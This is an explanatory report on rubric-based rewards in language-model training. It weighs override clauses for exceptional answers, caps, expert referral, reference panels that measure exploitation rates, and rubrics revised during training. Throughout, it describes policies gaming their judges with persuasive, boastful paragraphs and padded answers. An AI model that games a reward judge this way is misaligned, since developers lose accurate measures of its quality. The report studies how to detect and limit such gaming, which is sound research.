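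Their results also show that agreement between judges is weak evidence that a rubric is safe. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among three judges was only 0.32 for the rubrics that were hardest to exploit, compared with 0.56 for the easiest, on which 52% of attacks succeeded.

Requiring agreement can also exclude unconventional answers. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three examiners disagreed about questions that the marking rules left open. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that matched or nearly matched the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible. The study doesn't directly test unusual answers, because the examiners disagreed about how to mark the same essays, but it suggests that a second model will often confirm the conventional view. This isn't a problem for B, whose merit rests on standard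 medical knowledge, but an answer that correctly departed from standard practice would be at greater risk of exclusion.

### A limit on the number of overrides

A developer can also cap the number of overrides, for example at 50 per 10,000 answers, which is the rate of true exceptions in the audit example. The cap limits the damage if the other checks fail. If the policy learned to impress the judges enough to get overrides for 10% of the 9,950 ordinary answers, there would be 995 false overrides without the cap and at most 50 with it.

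The cap does not make the remaining overrides more accurate. If only the first judge has approved the answers and the cap selects 50 of its 239 overrides at random, about 8 are deserved and 42 are false. The cap then blocks most of the false overrides, but it also blocks 32 of the 40 deserved ones. Selecting the answers about which the judge is most confident would help only if the judge were more confident about deserving answers, and answer C's paragraph is there to make a judge confident. After a second judge with independent errors has also checked the answers, only 36 overrides remain, which is below the limit of 50, so the cap would have no effect.

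Alternatively, a developer could set a threshold for how strong the judge's case for an exception must be, chosen so that overrides are as rare as experts' exceptions in the audit. RULERS does something similar in its last step, which adjusts the judge's scores so that each score is about as common as it was among the human scores for the sample texts. But RULERS fixes its adjustment after fitting it. If the threshold were also fixed, a policy that learned to write answers above it could get any number of overrides, which a cap would prevent.

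Caps are also somewhat arbitrary. B could earn an override in one batch and lose it in the next because other answers had used up the allowance. The problem is worse when several answers to the same question share a merit. The draft capped bonus gives the point to every answer that meets the newly written criterion, but a cap on answers could force the developer to reward only some of them. Counting distinct merits instead of answers avoids this, because ten answers that all warn about the calf would count only once toward the cap.

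### Referral to a human expert

A doctor who checked the facts would probably reject C at once, since an ordinary plan offers everything C does. The doctor can also check whether the rest of the answer contradicts the quoted passage.

How much of a doctor's time the review takes depends heavily on the earlier checks. Suppose a training run has 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, or 512,000 answers in all. If a doctor spends five minutes on each referral, reviewing everything the first judge approves takes about 1,020 hours. Adding a second judge cuts this to about 150 hours if its errors are independent of the first judge's, or to about 560 if it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes. Unless the run waits for the doctor, the override comes too late for the update it was meant to change. The developer could give these answers their ordinary rubric score for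 now and save the confirmed exceptions for the next run.

Referral to a person can become the norm. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which about 70% of items had to go to people before the combined system was as accurate as human grading. That figure concerns ordinary grading, where a school can't ignore a doubtful answer. In training, an answer that nobody has time to review can keep its rubric score, though this means missing the exception if there was one.

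Nagl recommends that examiners form their own view before they see the model's proposed grade. Here, a doctor who receives only approved answers would know that two judges liked each one, even if the verdict were hidden. Mixing in ordinary answers with similar rubric scores would conceal which answers the judges approved, and would also show how often the doctor finds exceptions where the judges found none. Nagl leaves open whether examiners would notice a confident but wrong proposal. The probation supervisors approved officers' double-counting, which is a reason not to assume that examiners would.

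Experts also miss true exceptions, particularly outside their own specialty. A surgeon may undervalue a point that a specialist in blood disorders would recognise immediately. The developer can ask a second expert, but for some answers no available expert is good enough to judge them.

Nagl's proposal for legal grading combines several of these checks and allows a small component for overall quality, worth up to a tenth of the points. Graders could use it to reward a sound solution that nobody foresaw, provided they give a written reason. This component is similar to the capped bonus. The proposal draws on separate studies for its parts, but nobody has yet tested them together.

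### Excellence beyond the reviewers' competence

Even the best reviewers cannot reliably recognise an answer that is better than anything they could produce or follow. This problem may be worse for model judges. Nagl cites research in which judges without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves. A policy that surpasses its judge would then produce its most valuable answers on questions where the judge's approval is least reliable.

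Some merits can be confirmed by a method that doesn't depend on the reviewer's understanding of the whole answer.

| How to check the merit | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer accepts every step of an argument | Whether the result is new or important |
| Test | A program runs twice as fast and gives the same outputs | Behaviour in cases the test leaves out |
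| Later outcome | A forecast comes true | Whether it was skill or luck |
| Expert agreement only | Critics find a new reading of a poem illuminating | Whether it is insight or persuasion |

A scan could show whether a real patient who followed B's advice had a clot, but a training prompt usually has no patient who will act on the answer and report the outcome. A reviewer can still check the general claim, that a swollen and painful calf after knee surgery needs urgent examination, against medical guidance. B's merit is therefore easy to confirm, even for a reviewer who wouldn't have thought of it.

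Recent mathematics offers a clearer example of work that may be beyond its reviewers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or years to review a major result. When results are produced this quickly, referring all of them to human experts is not a practical safeguard.

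Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A mathematician who couldn't have found such a proof, and might struggle to follow it, can still trust that the conclusion follows. Someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, but that usually takes much less work than checking the proof.

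For now, checking the other main results depends on readers. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covered an earlier set of research problems, OpenAI wrote that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The day after the October release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof that had presumably looked sound enough to publish, and it revised fourteen others.

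Suppose a developer granted overrides for mathematical work only when Lean had accepted the proof. If the formal statement was right, this would prevent nearly all overrides for incorrect proofs, including convincing ones. It would also reject the other 58% of main results, many of which may be correct, until someone formalised them. Accepting proofs that had only convinced a judge would avoid this, but it would also reward well-hidden errors and create an incentive for a policy in training to hide them better.

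Lean can't establish that a result is new or important, and a correct proof of an unimportant statement would pass every mechanical check. OpenAI relied on human judgement to choose which results were significant enough to publish. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the company's independent advisory group called the release the start of a process, since people still need time to understand the work and relate it to existing mathematics.

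### Whether overrides are most wanted where they are least checkable

These examples support an argument against override clauses. If a program can check a merit, the developer can usually reward it directly. A proof by an unexpected method then earns full credit without an exception, as it does at the Mathematical Olympiad. If experts can describe the merit, the developer can add a criterion. The override would then apply mainly to importance, elegance, insight and sound judgement, where persuasive answers are most dangerous because reviewers have little to judge by except whether the answer convinces them.

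The argument is right about that last group. When a response offers a new reading of a poem, a quotation only identifies where the reading appears, and a second judge's approval only shows that another reader found it convincing. Agreement among several independent experts can be better evidence, and universities rely on it for most work in literature and law. But agreement that works well for students' essays may fail once a policy has trained on what makes experts agree.

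However, the argument assumes that the developer could have listed any merit a reviewer can check. Answer B is a counterexample, like Meehl's broken leg. Nobody can list every dangerous detail a patient might mention in passing, but once an answer warns about one, a doctor can confirm the warning in a minute.

Such merits are the best candidates for an override. The clause can demand a specific claim and a way to check it that doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer is. In medicine the check might be published guidance, and in programming it might be a test written after someone has seen the answer. A developer who accepts this restriction gives up rewarding the qualities that Sadler thought experienced markers could recognise but not describe. That is a real loss, but a judge that rewarded those qualities would have no independent way to tell B's kind of excellence from C's imitation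 of it.

The proportion of exceptions that can be checked is unknown. The audit could record what evidence would confirm each true exception, but the example audit has only three, far too few to estimate a proportion. Medical and technical questions probably have more checkable exceptions than essays or fiction, because the merits of an answer more often depend on a claim about the world. A creative-writing rubric might have almost none.

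## Watching overrides during training and revising the rubric

Checks that work at the start of training may fail later, because the policy changes while the judges stay the same. A developer who uses an override therefore has to keep measuring how many of its exceptions are deserved, and can do so by adapting measures that Mahmoud and colleagues designed for ordinary criteria. The developer can also use the exceptions to improve the rubric, without raising any scores.

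### A reference panel outside the reward

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on about 12,500 medical questions and twice on about 19,800 scientific ones. In each field, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. Every 25 steps, a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel used the same rubrics as the judge, but its grades never affected the reward, so the policy could not learn which answers the panel scored highly.

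With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the judge's scores rose sharply while the panel's improved much less and then levelled off. To see how much of the apparent progress was false, the researchers looked only at credit the policy had just gained:

$$\text{exploitation rate}_t=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

Here *w*ᵢₖ is the weight of criterion *k* for question *i*. *N*ᵢₖ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion at checkpoint *t* but did not at the previous checkpoint. *J*ᵢₖ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. A rate of 40% means that the panel unanimously rejects 40% of the newly credited weight.

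| Field | Judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

In medicine, the rate also rose by about 25 points when the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to train models two and four times as large. The damage was also visible in HealthBench scores, which rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, they reached 31.9% and stayed close to it. Fan and Yoon saw a similar divergence with a different policy and panel, even when their judge was the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

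The rate of false credits can rise even when their number does not. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, it gains few genuine credits, so false ones make up a larger share of new credits. A developer should therefore track the number of false credits as well as the rate.

The panel can also be wrong. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with human experts, its members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both. GPT-OSS-120B therefore agreed with the experts about as closely as the panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

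In about a third of 53,447 false credits, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted one. GPT-OSS-120B made far fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A judge could make the same mistake with the draft trigger for the knee question, which requires advice to be correct, unlisted, important and able to change what the person does next. It could grant the override for correct, unlisted advice without checking whether the advice changes anything. It would be safer to ask the judge about each condition separately and have a program grant the override only if every answer is yes.

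### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric and had it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

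In this formula, ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token. The researchers call Δ the self-internalization gap. It is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy's writing without the rubric becomes similar to its writing with the rubric.

The gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs, and its peak came within 100 steps of theirs. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the gap's peak gave a reason to stop training that the judge's own scores did not, since those kept rising until about the end.

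But it measures progress towards the rubric, so it is weak evidence about merits or faults that the rubric omits. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet judges who read the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model. If the gap widened after a developer introduced an override, the override might be drawing the policy away from the listed criteria, but it could still be applied to the wrong answers even if the gap kept closing.

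### Holistic judgement outside and inside the reward

In that medical run, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Safety | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
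| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to whether it was correct or avoided a fault. Answers nearly tripled in length during training. An override would add one more reward for something an answer contains.

Judges without the rubric noticed damage that the rubric missed, which seems to favour holistic judgement, but the policy had never trained against those judges. If their judgement had supplied the reward, the policy would have had an incentive to find whatever swayed them, and this experiment doesn't show how well their judgement would have held up. The judges also had more guidance than an override judge might get, since their instructions named five qualities and told them to count false claims. The effect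 was weaker on HealthBench questions, whose rubrics penalise more faults. Where both versions of the panel had a preference, the one without the rubric chose the untrained model about 57% of the time.

What these judges noticed was also mostly faults, which an upward override can't correct.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using an overall judgement as the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini rated each answer without a rubric. The policy improved on most of the nine measures, so an overall judgement can work as a reward without training collapsing. But it did worse on all nine than a policy trained with human-written rubrics. The rubric run used a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which may account for part of the difference.

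### An exploitation rate for overrides

For overrides, the corresponding measure is the share of newly granted exceptions that the panel rejects:

$$X_t=\frac{\text{new overrides that the panel rejects}}{\text{all new overrides}}$$

An override is new if no answer to the same question received one at the previous check. When overrides are rare, almost all of them are new. Once the policy has learned a way to get them, looking only at new overrides separates what it is learning now from what it already exploits.

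The panel should apply the trigger to a mixture of overridden and ordinary answers without seeing the judge's decisions. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as false only if all three panel members rejected it, because they wanted a cautious estimate of hacking. An override is an exception and should have to be justified, so the developer could count it as rejected unless at least two members support it.

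The model that approves overrides as a second judge should not also be on the panel, because the panel would then be prone to the same mistakes. The first panel review can show whether the second judge catches many of the first judge's false overrides. In the running example, about 11% of the overrides the second judge approves are false if its errors are independent of the first judge's, and 76% if it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes.

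### When to suspend the clause

A developer should set the rule for suspending the clause before training starts. Suppose the panel rejects 20 of the first 100 overrides, then reviews another 100 every 25 steps, for 20 reviews in a 500-step run. If the developer suspended the clause whenever the panel rejected 30 or more overrides in a review, chance alone would trigger at least one suspension in about a fifth of runs, even if the true rejection rate stayed at 20%.

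Requiring 30 rejections in two consecutive reviews cuts that risk to about 0.2%. If the true rate doubled to 40%, the rule would still suspend the clause after two reviews about 97% of the time. However, waiting for the second review means another 25 steps of training on bad exceptions. The rule also needs an absolute limit, such as half of all overrides, because a rate that starts at 76% and stays there never triggers an alarm based on change.

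Other signs can appear between reviews. Each has an innocent explanation, so someone should read a sample of the answers before acting.

| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides become much more common than exceptions were in the audit | The policy has learned how to win them | The policy is improving |
| Overridden answers to unrelated questions share phrases | The judge rewards the phrases | The answers share a real merit that needs a criterion |
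| Overridden answers meet fewer and fewer criteria | Persuasion is replacing content | More answers rightly postpone the requested plan |
| The judge's scores rise but the panel's don't | The policy is exploiting the judge | The panel overlooks a real merit |
| Judges without a rubric prefer an earlier checkpoint | Unlisted faults are growing | The judges prefer a different style |

Suspending the clause stops new rewards for exceptions, but the policy keeps what it has learned. It may keep writing boastful paragraphs that no longer earn a reward, because nothing penalises them either. The developer should therefore return to the last checkpoint before the rate rose and continue training from there without the clause. Before restoring the clause, they should repeat the matched-answer test on the current policy's writing.

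### Adding criteria during training

The main alternative to an override is to leave the exceptional answer's score alone and use the answer to improve the rubric. *Chasing the Tail* refines rubrics this way before training, and Rezaei and colleagues do so during training with a method called OnlineRubrics.

At each step, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria. The judge scores the current answers with the old and new criteria together before the policy is updated.

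The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers trained separately on general and expert questions. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare answers to general requests, and GPQA tests scientific knowledge.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Overall rating without a rubric | 42.2% | 51.0% | 34.5% |
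| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Same rubric, with criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Same rubric, with criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Pairs worked better than single answers on all three tests. A developer who wants to learn from answer B should therefore show it to the criterion writer beside answer A. But some of the gain came from longer answers. On the version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length, criteria from pairs raised the win rate only from 28.0% to 30.4%.

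Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. If *g* is the direction in which training should move the policy and *ĝ* is the direction in which the incomplete rubric moves it, then

$$\lVert g-\hat g\rVert\le S\sum_{k\ \text{omitted}}|w_k|$$

where *S* depends on the policy and not on the rubric. Adding an omitted criterion with the right weight lowers this limit on the error. By the same reasoning, adding a worthless criterion raises it by that criterion's weight, so the result supports adding criteria only if most of them are sound.

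The researchers' own example shows how easily a bad criterion could enter the rubric. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards saying that the gas turns limewater milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The researchers present this as a merit the rubric overlooks, but sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion based on the answer's claim would reward every answer that repeated the mistake.

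### Rubrics that evolve with the policy

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Each question has permanent criteria, which GPT-4.1 writes from an initial search. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers and adds criteria for new strengths and for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores. Without these added criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew as training continued.

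To keep the list short, the method discards an evolving criterion when every answer gets the same verdict on it, and keeps those whose verdicts vary most. This could remove the criteria for merits that an override is meant to reward. If one answer in 16 warns about the calf, the standard deviation of the verdicts is 0.24, compared with 0.5 for a criterion that half the answers meet. If no answer gives the warning the next time the question appears, the method discards the criterion. A developer should therefore make a criterion about serious harm permanent.

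The same filter is slow to remove bad criteria. If a criterion rewards self-praise, its verdicts keep varying until every answer contains self-praise, and by then the policy has learned to produce it.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a similar filter in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*. They also penalise length, because a policy can satisfy more criteria by writing more. *DR Tulu* reports that higher training rewards did not always bring better results on its tests. When the rubric keeps changing, a developer needs a fixed set of criteria to tell whether the policy is improving.

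Researchers disagree about how quickly rubrics should change. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates them within each training step and argues that updating once per pass through the data is too slow to keep up with the policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains its rubric writer on stored pairs of answers where the reward failed, while keeping the judge fixed. Shan and Shao warn that updating the policy and the rubric together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. Fast updates make sense when criteria have become too easy, but a criterion that requires a warning about a blood clot doesn't go out of date, so there is time to check it.

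### Revisions that must pass a test

In Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric, a model may propose clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion after each stage of training. The revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with a reference panel by more than 0.02 on 20 held-out cases and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

With Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.0% on a difficult part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6% for ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. Freezing both the wording and the weights of the criteria lowered the score by 3.2 points, so the revisions contributed to the gain. However, a new policy trained with the final rubric from the start scored only 9.0%. Each configuration ran once, but the result suggests that a rubric revised around one policy's errors may not suit the next policy.

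The test for revisions is weaker than it sounds. If each of the 20 cases has one verdict, changing one of them moves agreement by 0.05, more than twice the threshold. GPT-5.4-mini also served as judge, proposer, reviewer and reference panel, so a mistake it makes consistently could pass every check.

MetaRubric also couldn't add the missing criterion about the calf, because its revisions can clarify existing requirements but not add new ones. This restriction keeps the policy from inventing new ways to earn points. A developer who wants to learn from answer B has to relax the restriction and then test proposed revisions more strictly.

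### An override or a new criterion

| | Override | Criterion added in the same step | Criterion reviewed before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None if the judge decides alone | None | Until the question returns, or the next run |
| Cost | One extra verdict per answer | Eight comparisons per question and about eight extra criteria per answer | A search for exceptions, then a review of each proposal |
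| Other answers with the same merit | Receive credit only if the clause requires it | Receive credit | Receive credit once the criterion is in use |
| Effect of a persuasive answer | Usually one undeserved reward | A bad criterion can reward many answers | A reviewer can reject the criterion first |

The delay can be short. Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs went through all their questions five times in about a day and a half, so each question came back roughly every seven hours. A criterion approved within that time would be in place before the question came up again, and the policy would lose only one chance to learn from B.

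Review can also take less work than an override. With 64 questions and 16 answers to each, an override needs 1,024 extra verdicts at every training step. A developer who only wants new criteria can search a sample of the answers for exceptions instead, because no score depends on finding them all.

A persuasive answer is more dangerous when it changes the rubric than when it only wins an override. An override gives answer C one undeserved reward, but if the answer leads to the criterion "shows an understanding that goes beyond a checklist", every later answer to the question can earn points for the same boast. Even small changes to a rubric matter. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes experiments in which natural-looking edits to rubrics consistently shifted judges' preferences in one direction. However, a criterion is easier to check than a series of overrides,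 because it is a short text that someone can read and test once, while a judge makes a new decision about every override.

### How answer B becomes a criterion

Suppose the judge flags answer B and quotes its warning, but leaves its score at 0.5. A reviewer compares B with A and drafts a criterion for what B does better. The criterion's wording determines which other answers will benefit. The table includes answer D, which mentions blood clots but tells the man to walk further tomorrow.

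| Draft criterion | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows concern for the patient's safety | Met | Could be met by its claims | Met |
| Mentions the risk of a blood clot | Met | Not met | Met |
| Advises a medical examination of the swollen calf today | Met | Not met | Not met |

Only the last draft singles out B. A doctor checks it against medical guidance, and the developer runs the judge on the four matched versions of B from the earlier test. The judge's verdict on them should depend only on the warning.

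The new criterion also needs to be worth more than four points. The original ten are worth one point each, so A would otherwise stay ahead.

| Rubric | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With the calf criterion worth 1 point | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| With the calf criterion worth 5 points | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If these three answers were the whole group, at five points B's advantage would rise from −0.71 to +0.93 and C's would fall to −1.39, so training would then favour the warning over the boast.

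Finally, the developer can tell the model that writes the rubrics to look for similar dangers in other questions. A general criterion such as "warns about urgent symptoms" would be easy to exploit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, answers went from meeting 26% of safety-disclaimer criteria to meeting 60%, the largest increase for any type of criterion. The instruction should require each new criterion to name the symptom the user mentioned and the action it calls for. The developer should also test the instruction on questions that mention no urgent symptom, for which the model should add no criteria.
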